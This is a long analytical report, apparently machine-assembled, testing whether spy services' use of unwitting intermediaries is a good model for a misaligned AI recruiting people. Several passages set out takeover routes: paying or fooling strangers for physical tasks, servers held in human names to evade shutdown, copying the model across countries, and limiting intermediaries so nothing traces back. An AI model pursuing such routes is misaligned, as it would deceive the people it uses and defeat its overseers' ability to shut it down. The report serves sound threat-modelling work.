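# Spy services as a model for AI systems that use unwitting people: where the comparison fails

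## What spy services did with unwitting people, and why writers on AI cite it

An unwitting intermediary is a person who carries out a task without knowing who set it, what it is for, or both. Intelligence services relied on such people throughout the Cold War. In MKULTRA, a secret CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour, the agency used sham foundations to pay university scientists, most of whom did not know the money came from the CIA. Some writers on AI risk expect a misaligned AI system, meaning one with aims of its own, to do something similar. It would have no body, so it would need people to act for it, and those people would not have to know what they were working for. These writers cite the spy services as evidence that an AI could use people this way.

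The premise is true, but the conclusion is harder to judge because the services had embassies, a state to retreat to when things went wrong, and trained officers who could meet their recruits in person. An AI would have none of these, though it would have some things that no service had.

### The basic terms

The principal is whoever sets tasks for others to serve its own aims. In the historical cases, the principal is an intelligence service. An AI principal is an AI system that sets tasks for people to pursue aims its developers and users did not intend.

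A handler deals with an agent on the principal's behalf. The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* defines a handler as "the case officer who manages an agent". Managing covers recruiting the agent, giving instructions, paying, and watching for trouble. For example, an embassy official who meets a ministry clerk once a month to collect copied papers and hand over cash is a handler.

A cutout is a go-between who keeps people in two parts of an operation from knowing each other. The US Senate committee led by Frank Church, which investigated the American intelligence agencies, defined the term in its 1976 report as a person "used to conceal contact between members of a clandestine activity". A newsagent who takes an envelope from an officer in the morning and gives it to an agent in the evening is a cutout, whether or not he knows the envelope holds secrets.

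In a false-flag recruitment, the principal poses as someone else. A KGB manual on American facilities in North Africa, which survives in The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa*, explains why. Its author thought it "extremely rare" to find officials there with useful access who would keep up relations with a Soviet citizen. A recruiter who passed for something else avoided that problem. The recruit may know that he is giving away secrets and be wrong only about who receives them.

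A witting person knows whom the work is really for and what its real purpose is. The ministry clerk is witting if he knows that the embassy official works for a foreign service and what the service wants with the papers. Most of the MKULTRA scientists were unwitting. The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* defines a "floater" as someone whom a service uses once, now and then, "or even unknowingly".

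### Four things an intermediary may not know

"Unwitting" covers several kinds of ignorance, and officials noticed this long ago. The US Senate committee's glossary has an entry for the interview, in which a person knows that he is giving information but often lacks "awareness of the true connection or purposes of the interviewer". That entry already separates knowledge of the act from knowledge of the principal and the purpose. For a threat assessment that includes AI, four facts need separating:

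- that the task does harm
- what the task is for
- who the principal is
- that the principal is an AI

Suppose a courier carries a sealed box across town every Friday for a client who texts her. The client is an AI principal. The boxes hold patient files stolen from a clinic, and the AI sells the files to pay for the computers it runs on. At the start, the courier knows none of this and believes she is delivering printer parts for a repair shop.

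One Friday a box splits and she sees the files. She now knows that the task does harm, and she may still take the client for an ordinary thief with ordinary uses for the money. Had the client mentioned instead that the deliveries pay for rented computers, she would have known the purpose and seen no harm in it. Or she might notice that replies arrive within seconds at four in the morning and conclude that software writes them. That is less of a discovery than it seems. People already take jobs from AI agents on online marketplaces, quite openly, and the natural guess is that the software books deliveries for a human firm. To know that the principal is an AI, she would have to learn that no firm and no person stands behind the messages. Even then she could not tell anyone which system it was or where it ran. (The reverse does not hold: anyone who knew exactly which system the principal was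 would also know that it was an AI.)

People learn each of these facts in different ways, so evidence about one is weak evidence about another. A scientist could take CIA money for years without learning its source because nothing in his daily laboratory work pointed to it. That tells us little about how long a courier would go on carrying stolen files without learning what they were. History offers no evidence about the fourth fact, since every past principal was human. It is also unclear which discovery would make a person stop. A courier might go to the police if she saw the files, but might not care if she learned that an AI was paying her. It is therefore incomplete to say that somebody "did not know" without specifying the missing fact, which needs to be done each time in the sections that follow.

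### From forum scenarios to Karnofsky's essay

Developers train an AI system to pursue aims they choose, but the training can fail. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from the ones its developers and users intended. To act on those aims, such a system could write messages and programs and perhaps move money, but it could not carry a box or open a door. Many transactions also require a legal person, who can own a building or be the tenant on a lease. The machines that the system runs on are in a building owned by somebody else, who can switch them off.

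MIRI, a Californian research group concerned with AI risk, argued in a 2014 forum post, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, that any takeover story needs some step by which an "ethereal resident of a computer" gains "command over a lot of physical resources". The group quoted an older story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, as the classic answer. In the story, the AI goes online to find someone who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into doing a piece of physical work without understanding its purpose. MIRI asked for other routes, preferably ones that used only technology ordinary scientists would expect within fifteen years.

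One reply comes close to the present claim. The commenter imagined an AI that split itself into thousands of invented identities, earned money online, and paid for projects run by "unwitting humans" who thought it was a generous investor. Another reader, discussing an AI in control of a large company, said the public would probably come up with the cover story without being asked, since commentators already spent much effort explaining Google's odder investments.

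Other readers were unimpressed. One called the exercise a request for "scary stories" and wanted the AI's assumed technology, computing needs and motives set out before any analysis began. A second offered a parody set in 1920, in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone. He meant that in such stories the AI gets credit for work that the underlying technology would soon do for everyone. A third asked whether an AI at the head of a company would really control it, or would have only the freedom that people allow someone in that role. This question matters for unwitting helpers too, because people follow instructions that fit what they take the job to be and tend to question orders far outside it. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on how often a stranger would cooperate, or for how long. One defender of MIRI noted that governments also gather experts to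 imagine worst cases before trying to prevent them.

Eight years later, Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) placed the idea in a fuller scenario. The essay assumed, without arguing for it, that AI systems would turn against people, and asked what would happen if many systems with roughly human abilities coordinated to overthrow humanity. Its main argument is about how many copies of an AI could run at once. Karnofsky supposed that an AI needs about 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or some 300 million years, so whoever trained the system could instead run several hundred million copies for a year. Each copy could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.

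People could unplug the AIs' servers, so Karnofsky argued that the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could run safe from shutdown. Human allies could rent the servers and acquire the buildings. On paper everything would belong to people, which would make it "very hard for authorities to detect and respond to the danger". He expected AIs to win these allies through deception, threats, or honest promises of good treatment later.

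Most of these helpers would know much of what they were doing. Someone who accepts a promise of favour under a future AI government is witting, and someone under threat at least knows that something is wrong. The word "unwitting" appears once in the essay, where people build robots without knowing that AIs can take control of them. Karnofsky also conceded in his notes that an AI might not need a person for every step, since it could rent server time by posing as a customer or sign some contracts itself. The essay therefore supports the view that a misaligned AI would have uses for people, but gives much less support to the view that such an AI would depend on unwitting people.

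The two scenarios also differ in duration. Yudkowsky's story needs one person for one job, but a headquarters held in people's names needs tenants and account holders for months or years. The longer the arrangement lasts, the more chances they have to wonder about it.

Karnofsky drew comparisons with civil wars and with a hostile population of skilled people on another planet who could act only through the internet, but we can't learn from either how an individual helper behaves. Spy services look like a better source because they directed real people at a distance and kept records of the results. The best documents for the comparison come from the services themselves.

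### People whom the services never recruited

In 1977 the KGB printed 220 copies of a training manual by Colonel V. M. Maksimov on "confidential contacts". An English translation is in *The Lubyanka Files*, the Free Russia Foundation's collection of KGB training manuals, and Michael Weiss described the manual in New Lines Magazine's *You Don’t Have to Be Recruited to Work for Russian Intelligence*. A confidential contact could be a politician, scientist, businessman or reporter, and usually had no state secrets to give. An officer under diplomatic cover could meet him openly, as diplomats routinely do, and never had to reveal that he was an intelligence officer. Weiss reads this as the lasting difference between a contact and an agent, because the service always eventually tells an agent his true role.

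Maksimov's cases show how far such a relationship could go. "Deputy", a member of parliament in a liberal democracy, already favoured friendly relations with the Soviet Union. The KGB station asked him to help bring down a government that had taken an anti-Soviet line. He raised a parliamentary inquiry on points the KGB had suggested and won over several undecided colleagues, and the government lost a vote of confidence. "Lan", a leading politician, was an anti-communist and told the officer so. The officer avoided the subject of socialism and persuaded him that passing on his government's plans and the content of its talks with the Americans served his own political views.

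These are the KGB's own accounts, written to teach officers that the method worked, and the code names make them hard to check. Even if they are accurate, they show something narrower than the claim about AI requires. Deputy knew what he was doing in parliament and wanted the result. He also knew that the people who prompted him represented the Soviet Union. He probably did not know that they were intelligence officers, though even that is Weiss's inference (he wrote that the KGB "almost certainly" did not tell Deputy). Of the four facts, Deputy lacked only part of the third. Someone who mistakes a Soviet spy for a Soviet diplomat is far closer to the truth than a courier who thinks she works for a repair shop.

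A third case shows when the arrangement stopped working. The KGB was cultivating two officials at a political party's headquarters, "Vir" and "Gek". Vir then moved to a government agency whose staff were not allowed to meet foreign representatives. Because open meetings with him were now impossible, the KGB decided to recruit him properly, which meant that he would learn whom he was working for. Gek stayed with the party, where talking to a Soviet representative was legal, and remained a contact. At least in this pair of cases, the KGB was content with a half-informed helper as long as the relationship could pass for something ordinary and legal, and preferred one who knew whom he was working for once it could not.

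Soviet and Hungarian official texts show that the category was not one colonel's invention. Weiss (2019), in *Summaries of Newly Obtained KGB Training Manuals*, reported that a 1967 KGB dictionary already distinguished confidential contacts from agents, of which it listed at least fifteen types. Hungary's interior ministry issued a top-secret textbook on the subject, Borsányi and Vértes (1983), *A hálózaton kívüli kapcsolatok helye, szerepe és jelentősége a hírszerző munkában* (roughly, "the place, role and significance of contacts outside the network in intelligence work"). Weiss also argued in New Lines Magazine that contacts must have far outnumbered agents, because agents were so much harder to recruit and keep. He gave no figures, but the reasoning is plausible. The services therefore planned in writing to use people they never formally recruited, and they had officers on the spot who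 could judge each person face to face.

This report considers whether an AI principal could do without such officers and the support behind them. It starts with protection, meaning the diplomatic cover and safe home country that determined how much exposure harmed a service. It then covers handling, the work that officers did in person, which Russia now largely forgoes when it hires low-level agents online for small acts of sabotage. Next come the things an AI would add, followed by the handicaps that would expose it or hold it back. The record of how long unwitting people stayed unaware follows these topics because it comes from networks that had the services' protection and handling, so the durations need adjusting before they can be applied to an AI. The report ends with an estimate of how soon an AI principal's network would be discovered, which depends on all of these factors.

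## Check what protected the spies: diplomatic cover, safe havens, escape and impunity

When an operation went wrong, an intelligence officer could usually avoid a long stay in a foreign prison. Many officers had diplomatic immunity. Others escaped to a home country that would not extradite them, and some who were imprisoned came home in an exchange. An AI principal would have none of these protections. Their absence would change little for an unwitting intermediary, because the protections covered officers and some witting agents but hardly ever people who did not know whom they served. It would matter more to the principal, since a service could survive exposure and an AI might not.

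### Diplomatic immunity and expulsion

Nearly every state belongs to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a 1961 treaty on how countries treat each other's embassies. Under Article 29, the host country may not arrest or detain a diplomat. Under Article 31, its courts may not try him for a crime, though his own country's courts can. The host can instead declare him *persona non grata*, meaning unwelcome, under Article 9, at any time and without giving reasons. His government must then recall him or end his posting. European governments have sent home hundreds of Russian officers this way since 2022.

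Intelligence services place officers in embassies largely for diplomatic immunity (New York Times article in the Malay Mail, 2017). In an ordinary spying case, it protects only one of the two people involved. If the police catch an embassy official taking papers from a ministry clerk, the official flies home and the clerk stands trial.

Diplomatic immunity comes with the post, so officers who live abroad as business people or under invented identities do not have it. Governments also need a reason to respect it. In *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, an introduction to the treaty for the United Nations, the legal scholar Eileen Denza counted reciprocity among the causes of the treaty's success. A government that jails foreign diplomats can expect other governments to jail its own. An AI principal neither sends nor receives diplomats, so no government would have that reason to spare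 it.

An embassy building can also shelter people without immunity, because under Article 22 the police may not enter unless the head of the mission agrees. The ground still belongs to the host country, but the practical effect is similar to entering foreign soil, the comparison a Malaysian lawyer made in the Malay Mail article. The guest is safe as long as he stays inside and the embassy's government wants him there. Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian dictator, fled to the Vatican's mission in Panama City in 1989 and had to leave after ten days, when the Vatican declined to give him asylum.

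### A home country that will not hand them over

An officer without immunity has to leave the country before the police reach him. Once he is home, the country where he committed the crime must ask for his extradition, and his own government can refuse. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens.

The case of the Egyptian imam Abu Omar shows how safe an officer could be at home, even after investigators had identified him. In February 2003 CIA officers seized Abu Omar on a street in Milan, where he had asylum, and flew him to Cairo, where interrogators tortured him. Italian investigators identified the Americans responsible, but the justice minister declined to seek their extradition or an international wanted notice, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *The CIA's abduction and extrajudicial transfer to Egypt of the imam Abu Omar* (2016). In 2009 a Milan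 court tried them in their absence and convicted 22 CIA staff and one American military officer. It acquitted three others who had diplomatic immunity, but an appeal court later convicted them too, bringing the total to the 26 that the American Society of International Law reported.

The European Court ruled against Italy, finding that those responsible had enjoyed impunity. It blamed the Italian government and praised the investigators. Italy never asked Washington for extradition, so it never learned whether Washington would refuse. The Italian government also declared important evidence a state secret, and Italy's highest criminal court then quashed the convictions of five Italian intelligence officers. Italy's president pardoned three of the Americans, including the CIA's chief in Milan. So a good part of the protection came from the country where the crime took place, whose government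 did not want a quarrel with an ally.

A convicted officer like Sabrina de Sousa was safe in the United States but ran a risk whenever she left it. De Sousa, a former CIA officer and one of the 26, denied any part in the abduction. She held Portuguese nationality, and police arrested her in Portugal in 2015. Portugal was about to hand her to Italy in February 2017 when the Italian president cut her remaining sentence from four years to three, which allowed her to ask for an alternative to prison. According to Just Security, this happened one day before the planned transfer. In Euronews' *Ex-CIA officer avoids extradition to Italy in "rendition" case* (2017), she said the matter had been on her mind for two years.

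### Escape, resettlement and prisoner exchanges

An agent who spies on his own country has no home government to protect him. A service may prepare to smuggle a valuable agent out of the country, which is called exfiltration. In 1985 British intelligence took Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain for years, across the Finnish border in the boot of a diplomatic car. The escape relied on diplomatic cover, but his wife and daughters had to stay in the Soviet Union for another six years.

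The agent then needs somewhere to live. Under a 1949 provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the CIA's director, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service can together grant a foreigner permanent residence, even if immigration law would otherwise keep him out. His admission must serve national security or be essential to the intelligence mission. His immediate family may come with him, but they count toward a limit of 100 people a year, which would leave room for 33 agents if each brought a spouse and one child.

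The CIA (1949) told the House Armed Services Committee that the provision was part of the intelligence mission and unrelated to the humanitarian immigration proposals of the time. So Congress was not offering entry to everyone the agency had put in danger. The wording does not exclude someone who helped unknowingly, but the CIA would have to want him in the country and would presumably have to tell him why he needed to leave his own.

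Prisoner exchanges help spies who are caught. On 1 August 2024, Russia and several Western countries exchanged 24 prisoners at Ankara airport. Sixteen people left Russian custody, most of them imprisoned for condemning the invasion of Ukraine or opposing Vladimir Putin (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2024). Eight Russians returned to Russia. One was Vadim Krasikov, who was serving a life sentence in Germany for murdering a Chechen dissident in Berlin. Two others were Artyom and Anna Dultsev, a couple who had lived in Slovenia under false identities and so had no immunity. Putin met the eight at the airport in Moscow and promised them state awards, according to DW's *Russia releases prisoners in major exchange deal with West*.

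Prisoner exchanges are slow and uncertain. Krasikov waited almost five years, and Russia needed prisoners whom Western governments wanted badly enough to make a trade. Exchanges can also free people who aren't intelligence officers, since the eight returned to Russia included convicted hackers. But none of the eight appears to have worked for Russia unknowingly. The Dultsevs' children, who travelled with them, seem to have been the only unwitting people in the group, as they had not known that they were Russian.

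### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

The operation that killed Kim Jong-nam, the elder half-brother of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, involved most of these protections. Kim Jong-nam had lived abroad for years after falling out of favour. On 13 February 2017, as he prepared to check in for a flight at Kuala Lumpur airport, two women approached him and, according to the police, smeared the nerve agent VX on his face. He died within two hours. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, both said they had thought it was a prank for a video.

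Aisyah told her story to the South China Morning Post after her release. She was working as a masseuse in Kuala Lumpur in January 2017 when a taxi driver put her in touch with a man called James, who said he was a Japanese television producer. He paid her 400 ringgit (about 95 dollars) to play a prank on three strangers in a shopping centre while he filmed. Her massage work paid 20 ringgit per customer. More pranks followed, and a second man, "Chang", who spoke her language, took over from James.

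Huong's lawyers told the court a similar story. They showed airport camera footage from Hanoi, dated eleven days before the killing, in which she ran up to a man and apparently touched his face from behind. Radio Free Asia's *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says* reported that she had also appeared in two prank videos by a Vietnamese YouTube producer in 2016, for about 13 dollars each. The offer may have looked to her like more of the same work.

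The women knew the men who instructed them only by pseudonyms. Police identified four North Koreans who had been at the airport that morning. DW's *The Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2018) reports that cameras filmed the four after the attack, in different clothes, meeting an embassy official and an employee of the North Korean state airline. They left Malaysia the same day, and police believed they had gone on to Pyongyang.

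The women stayed in Malaysia, and police arrested Huong at the same airport terminal two days after the killing and Aisyah a day later. The Associated Press' *Chronology of key events in the killing of Kim Jong Nam* records that police were looking for seven North Koreans by 19 February. Investigators had therefore identified most of the suspected organisers within a week, but they could not put any of the seven on trial.

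The suspects escaped trial in different ways. The four who had flown out were beyond the reach of Malaysian police unless North Korea handed them over, and it did not do so when Malaysia's police chief asked. Hyon Kwang-song, the embassy's second secretary, had diplomatic immunity. Kim Uk-il, the airline employee, did not, but the police could not arrest him while he stayed in the embassy, where Ri Ji-u was also hiding. The police arrested one other North Korean, a chemist who had no such protection, and held him for two weeks before deporting him for lack of evidence.

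The three men in the embassy got home through a bargain between the two governments. Malaysia expelled the North Korean ambassador in early March. North Korea then barred Malaysians in the country from leaving, and Malaysia did the same to North Koreans. At the end of the month, North Korea let nine Malaysians fly home, and Malaysia gave up Kim's body and let the three men leave. The police chief said that investigators had taken the men's statements and no longer needed the men, according to Radio Free Asia's *Kim murder case 'not compromised' by release of North Koreans* (2017). That was probably not the main reason, since their release was part of the deal.

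Reports differ on which of the men was James, the recruiter. Radio Free Asia identified him as Ri Ji-u, who left the embassy under the deal. DW named one of the four men who fled on the first day. In both versions, he reached North Korea while the woman he had recruited was in a Malaysian prison.

### What the two women knew

Prosecutors argued that the women knew they were handling poison. They cited airport footage of both women hurrying to separate washrooms after the attack, holding their hands away from their bodies. Prosecutors also said the rehearsals were training for a murder, according to Business Insider's *The women who killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother*.

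In August 2018 the trial judge ruled that this evidence was strong enough for the defence to have to answer it. He thought the women looked tense before they washed their hands and relaxed afterwards, and he had "no slightest doubt" that they were washing off the poison. He did not accept the prank story and inferred a "well-planned conspiracy" between the women and the four men (Euronews, *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother*, 2018).

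The defence replied that the women had only followed instructions. They had not left the country or thrown away the clothes that carried traces of VX. Aisyah's lawyer later said that they washed their hands because the liquid was oily. Aisyah has since said that she never touched Kim. She said that Huong reached him first, and that she got scared and ran. Her account conflicts with the judge's finding that the two acted together.

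Much of this evidence fits both accounts. Anyone might wash off a sticky liquid, and both an actress and an assassin would rehearse. Huong's return to the terminal two days later is harder to explain if she knew that she had killed a man there. Against that, the judge had seen six months of evidence, though neither woman had testified yet.

In March 2019 prosecutors withdrew the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason in court, and the judge released her without acquitting her. The Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* reported that the attorney general had written to an Indonesian minister that he had considered "the good relations" between their two countries. Three weeks later, after appeals from Vietnam's government, Huong pleaded guilty to causing hurt with a dangerous weapon. She was freed on 3 May. Her plea is weak evidence of what she had known, because it removed the risk of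 a death sentence and got her out of prison within about a month.

No verdict settled the dispute over whether the women knew that the task did harm. Even if the prosecution was right that they knew about the poison, they may have had no idea that they were working for North Korea, because the men had used false names and posed as Japanese and Chinese television producers. The judge said he could not confirm that the killing was political.

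### The people left behind

None of the protections that got the men home helped the two women, who had no immunity and no refuge in the embassy. North Korea could have asked for the women as well as its own men in exchange for the nine Malaysians it was holding, but no report suggests that it did. The women's own governments helped them instead, after they had spent more than two years in custody. An intermediary's own government could help her in the same way whether a foreign service or an AI had used her.

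Aisyah's lawyer, Gooi Soon Seng, was only partly right in thinking that the organisers were indifferent to the women because the women knew too little to expose anyone. The women could not name the men, but camera footage of them together helped the police identify the organisers. By then this mattered little to North Korea, because the men had left or were inside the embassy.

More generally, protection rarely reaches unwitting people because an escape plan helps only someone who knows she may have to escape. If a service told an intermediary to be ready to leave the country, she would learn that the job was not what it seemed. She would then be partly witting and might refuse to go on.

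For the same reason, an AI's inability to protect people is unlikely to deter unwitting intermediaries. The courier who believes she delivers printer parts has never asked what her client would do for her if the police came, because she sees no reason why they would. She would still take the job if the client were an AI with no embassy or country, and she would be in the same position if the police stopped her with stolen files in the box.

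A ministry clerk who knows he is committing treason will want to know how he can escape, and a spy service can offer him a new life in another country. Karnofsky's AIs had to win allies partly by promising to treat them well later, but that promise is worth little to someone who may soon be in prison. An AI that cannot offer protection would therefore have more trouble recruiting witting helpers, and it might turn to unwitting ones, who would not think to ask for protection.

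### Staying near and trying again

This argument leaves out an indirect benefit. Officers who expect to get home safely can stay close to the people they use, notice when something goes wrong, and try again. On that view, the operation depended on the protections even though the women gained nothing from them.

The Kim case gives this some support. By Aisyah's account, the men flew her to Phnom Penh for an attempt that failed, apparently because Kim had changed his travel plans, and a trip to Macau fell through in the same way. When she had doubts, James answered them. On the morning of the killing, she turned up an hour late after a party and found Chang waiting in a coffee shop. The plan survived these setbacks because someone was present to adjust it.

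But the men could stand in the airport safely mainly because they had a flight out and a government at their destination that would shelter them. None of the four who fled that day seems to have had diplomatic status. They could enter Malaysia easily because North Koreans didn't need a visa, and they had to leave before the police knew whom to look for. The embassy may have helped, since the defence pointed to an employee who had arranged some of their travel.

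The men also made all their repairs before anyone discovered the plot. Afterwards they could not return to reassure the women or keep them quiet. Malaysia scrapped visa-free entry for North Koreans and expelled the ambassador, which would have made it harder for a new team to work there. The protections saved the men but did not preserve their network in Malaysia. North Korea could still send other officers elsewhere. It had already tried several times to kill Kim, according to Business Insider, which cited The New York Times.

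So the reply is right about the period before discovery but mostly wrong about the period after. An AI could not wait in a coffee shop, although it could send more messages to someone who was late. After losing a network, it could also start again with new people, as a state can, if it was still running.

### What an AI has in place of a home country

No court can put an AI in prison. An AI does not run the risk of arrest that de Sousa faced whenever she travelled, and it does not need to flee the country before the police arrive.

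An AI system needs computers, accounts and money, all of which are in some country and usually controlled by a company. A data-centre operator can switch off a customer's machines, a bank can freeze an account, and an online platform can close one. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze, but an exchange can refuse to convert it into ordinary money. These steps can be far quicker than action against a person. Italy spent years trying CIA officers who never appeared in court, whereas a company that finds an unauthorised program on its own servers can shut it down without a trial or another government's permission.

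In Karnofsky's scenario, the servers are rented and the buildings owned by humans, who have legal rights, so the police would normally need a warrant to enter and evidence to get one. This may be the closest that an AI comes to diplomatic immunity, although here the intermediary protects the principal, which reverses the usual relationship. The protection would be fairly weak, because a tenant who finds out what is running in her building can let the police in herself.

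An AI might also seek a safe haven by copying the model to computers in several countries. If one government shut down a site, the copies elsewhere would keep running until someone found them. How long they lasted would depend on the hosts. A host who did not know about the copy would shelter it only until he noticed it. A government or criminal group that found the system useful might keep a copy on purpose, and that could last much longer. But such a host could switch the machines off or use the system for its own purposes, which would put the AI in something like Noriega's position. North Korea had its own reasons to take its men back, and Putin thanked the returning prisoners for serving their country. It is unclear why any government would feel a comparable loyalty to a runaway AI.

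The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026 by the evaluation group METR, found that AI agents inside the leading developers could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected this to change within months, and developers have since released stronger models, so the finding may understate an AI's ability to sustain such operations today.

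An AI without a secure base has more to lose from a failed intermediary than North Korea had. After the killing of Kim Jong Nam, Malaysia expelled North Korea's ambassador and ended easy entry for its citizens, but North Korea kept its officers. If a courier's arrest led investigators to an AI's only servers, the operation could end that day. Tracing the servers might take many steps, since the police would have no footage of handlers and would have to follow payments and messages. Even so, such an AI would have good reason to use fewer people than a spy service would, or to use them only for tasks that could not lead back to its computers.

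### The protections and their nearest AI equivalents

| Protection | Whom it covered | Effect on the intermediary | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic immunity | Officers with a diplomatic post | None: police could arrest her while the officer went home | The property rights of people who hold its servers and accounts in their names |
| Refuge in an embassy | Anyone the embassy took in, for as long as it wanted them | None in the Kim case | A computer whose owner has not noticed what is running on it |
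| A home country that refuses extradition | Officers and other nationals who got home | Left the two women as the only suspects on trial in the Kim case | A copy of the model in a country whose authorities will not act |
| Exfiltration and resettlement | A few valued agents, nearly all witting, and their families | None, unless the service told her that she was in danger | Copying the model to other computers, which rescues the AI and nobody else |
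| Prisoner exchange | Officers and others whom a government wanted back | None in the August 2024 exchange | None, since an AI has no prisoners to offer |
| A friendly government that declines to pursue the case | CIA staff and Italian officers in the Abu Omar case | None for the two women, whose own governments lobbied for them | A government or company that finds the system too useful to switch off |

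## Check what handlers did in person, and what was lost when they worked remotely

Handlers met their agents to judge them, win their trust, notice their doubts, check their work and end the relationship without trouble. An AI principal could do none of this in person. Russia's recent sabotage in Europe suggests that such meetings matter less for a short paid job than for a long career as a spy. Russia has hired people there largely through messages and middlemen, with some loss of skill and reliability. But it still had people on the spot who did part of the work that officers used to do.

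### What a handler did face to face

A service has to find out whether a potential spy has secrets to give and whether he works for the other side. *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage* (Cunliffe, 2023) cites the former CIA officer David Gioe, who argued that meeting in person is the best way for officers to assess their agents. An officer who only exchanges messages may not know who is writing them. In one case Cunliffe describes, a Russian operative pressured an American diplomat by email. The diplomat reported it, and American security officials replied in the diplomat's name and arranged a meeting with the Russian.

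Meeting agents in person did not guarantee their loyalty either. After the Second World War, Soviet intelligence recruited Japanese prisoners of war and sent them home, where they first reported by radio. According to Riehle (2026), in *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works*, a KGB officer in Japan later took over handling two of them in person. One, Masaji Shii, became a linguist for US Army counterintelligence and did it serious damage. The other, Mitsuhashi Masao, was working for the Americans.

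An unwitting intermediary needs less vetting. A courier who thinks she is delivering printer parts doesn't know there is an operation to betray, so her client mainly needs to know whether she will turn up and leave the box closed. A client who misjudges her loses a parcel, and perhaps more if she goes to the police.

The courier also needs less trust than a spy does. A foreign official who agrees to spy may face prison or execution, and Cunliffe argues that the bond that leads him to take that risk develops best face to face. Victor Cherkashin, a former KGB officer, found that asking someone to spy without getting to know him first put great psychological pressure on him and often failed. The courier only has to believe that her client will pay, and she can check that after her first delivery.

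Noticing doubt probably matters more with an unwitting person than with a spy. A spy may lose his nerve, but he already knows whom he works for, whereas an unwitting courier who begins to wonder may find out. A handler who met her in person could see her hesitate and offer an explanation, as the man called James did for one of the women in the Kim Jong-nam case. In a chat, a slow reply might mean doubt, a flat battery or a conversation with the police. But distance also has an advantage for the principal, because a courier who never meets her client has no face, accent or car to wonder about. It is unclear whether this outweighs the difficulty of noticing doubt.

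Checking that the work was done matters equally in both cases, and a photograph can sometimes replace a visit. Ending the relationship is much harder with a spy than with the courier, whose client could stop sending jobs, at least while she suspected nothing. The Soviet services recruited some West Germans during visits to East Germany, and a number of them dropped out of contact once they got home. Riehle writes that "illegals", Soviet officers living abroad under false identities, were assigned to find these people and put them back to work.

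### The dispute over remote handling

Intelligence specialists disagree about how much of a handler's work can be done online. They mostly argue about witting spies with access to secrets, who are harder to recruit than people who run errands for pay.

Cunliffe considers the hardest targets, senior officials living in Moscow and Beijing. Security services there watch both the streets and the internet, so any contact may expose the official or lead the officer into a trap. The officer should contact only someone he already has reason to trust, but he cannot build that trust without contact. Cunliffe calls this the "tradecraft paradox" and concludes that it will severely limit recruiting such people over the internet.

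The paradox holds only when a security service watches the recruit closely and the recruit is hard to replace. Neither is true of most couriers. Cunliffe himself expects online methods to work better outside the two capitals. He also describes "Li", a low-level agent in China. A foreign handler ran Li for several years through a Chinese messaging service, and when the authorities went through the handler's old messages, they found about forty more suspects. The story comes from Chinese state media, but if it is accurate, remote handling lasted for years in a closely watched country and left a written record that in-person meetings would not have.

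Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, expects human officers to become more important as AI improves. Thomas Mulligan is a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, and his article appeared in the CIA's journal. He argues that AI will make intercepted messages and satellite pictures cheap for every country, so secrets that only a person can supply will be worth more. He also expects AI to fill electronic channels with convincing fakes. In his model, one part of what a speaker says tracks the truth and another is pure persuasion, and listeners cannot separate them, so the better machines become at persuasion, the more listeners should discount whatever they did not hear in person.

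If people do become this wary, it would hinder an AI principal more than a spy service, which can still send someone to a meeting. But the courier doesn't need to believe much of what her client tells her as long as she gets paid. Mulligan also grants that AI already rivals people at persuasion in some bounded settings. He leaves covert action, which would include sabotage, out of his argument and says only that the effects of AI there are "profound". In a footnote, he imagines a surveillance AI that needs somebody to inspect a piece of rubbish and advertises the job to people nearby for a small fee. He doesn't suggest that anyone would have to meet the person who takes the job.

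The case for AI comes from *The Digital Case Officer*, a September 2025 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. The report argues that AI could assist every phase of recruiting and running a spy, from finding candidates to advising them on their safety. It drew on workshops with intelligence experts and people from the AI industry. It opens with a story, written by a language model, about a case officer in 2028. In the story, an AI system strikes up a conversation with a foreign researcher on a technical message board. After about a week, the researcher is willing to keep talking, and a human officer takes over and arranges a meeting.

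So even the successful operation that the report imagines ends with two people meeting in person. The report is inconsistent about why. One chapter says an algorithm cannot build the trust that leads someone to betray his country, but a later one describes an AI that the target takes for an understanding friend. SCSP tested neither claim. It also warned that a spy who learned he had risked his life for a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating. Someone who unwittingly runs errands for an AI has risked less, at least as far as she knows, and might not mind finding out.

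SCSP and its critics all want a human officer to deal with the valuable spy. Schrijver and Wielders (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *From shadows to screens*, a study of public online campaigns. They found that these campaigns suit a first contact but cannot replace the access, leverage and control of covert handling. One of the campaigns invites Russian soldiers to surrender to Ukraine. By October 2025 it had received 52,000 applications and confirmed just over 400 surrenders and defections through its own channels, fewer than one per hundred applications. Its staff said the real number was higher, and a soldier who applies still has to get away from his unit. Even so, many more people will answer a message than will do something dangerous.

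### Russia's campaign in Europe

None of these works tested whether strangers will do small jobs for a principal they never meet. Russia has come closest to testing this, since the expulsions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reported from court records and security sources that Russia was short of experienced people on the ground and turned to low-level agents it found on the messaging app Telegram and similar networks.

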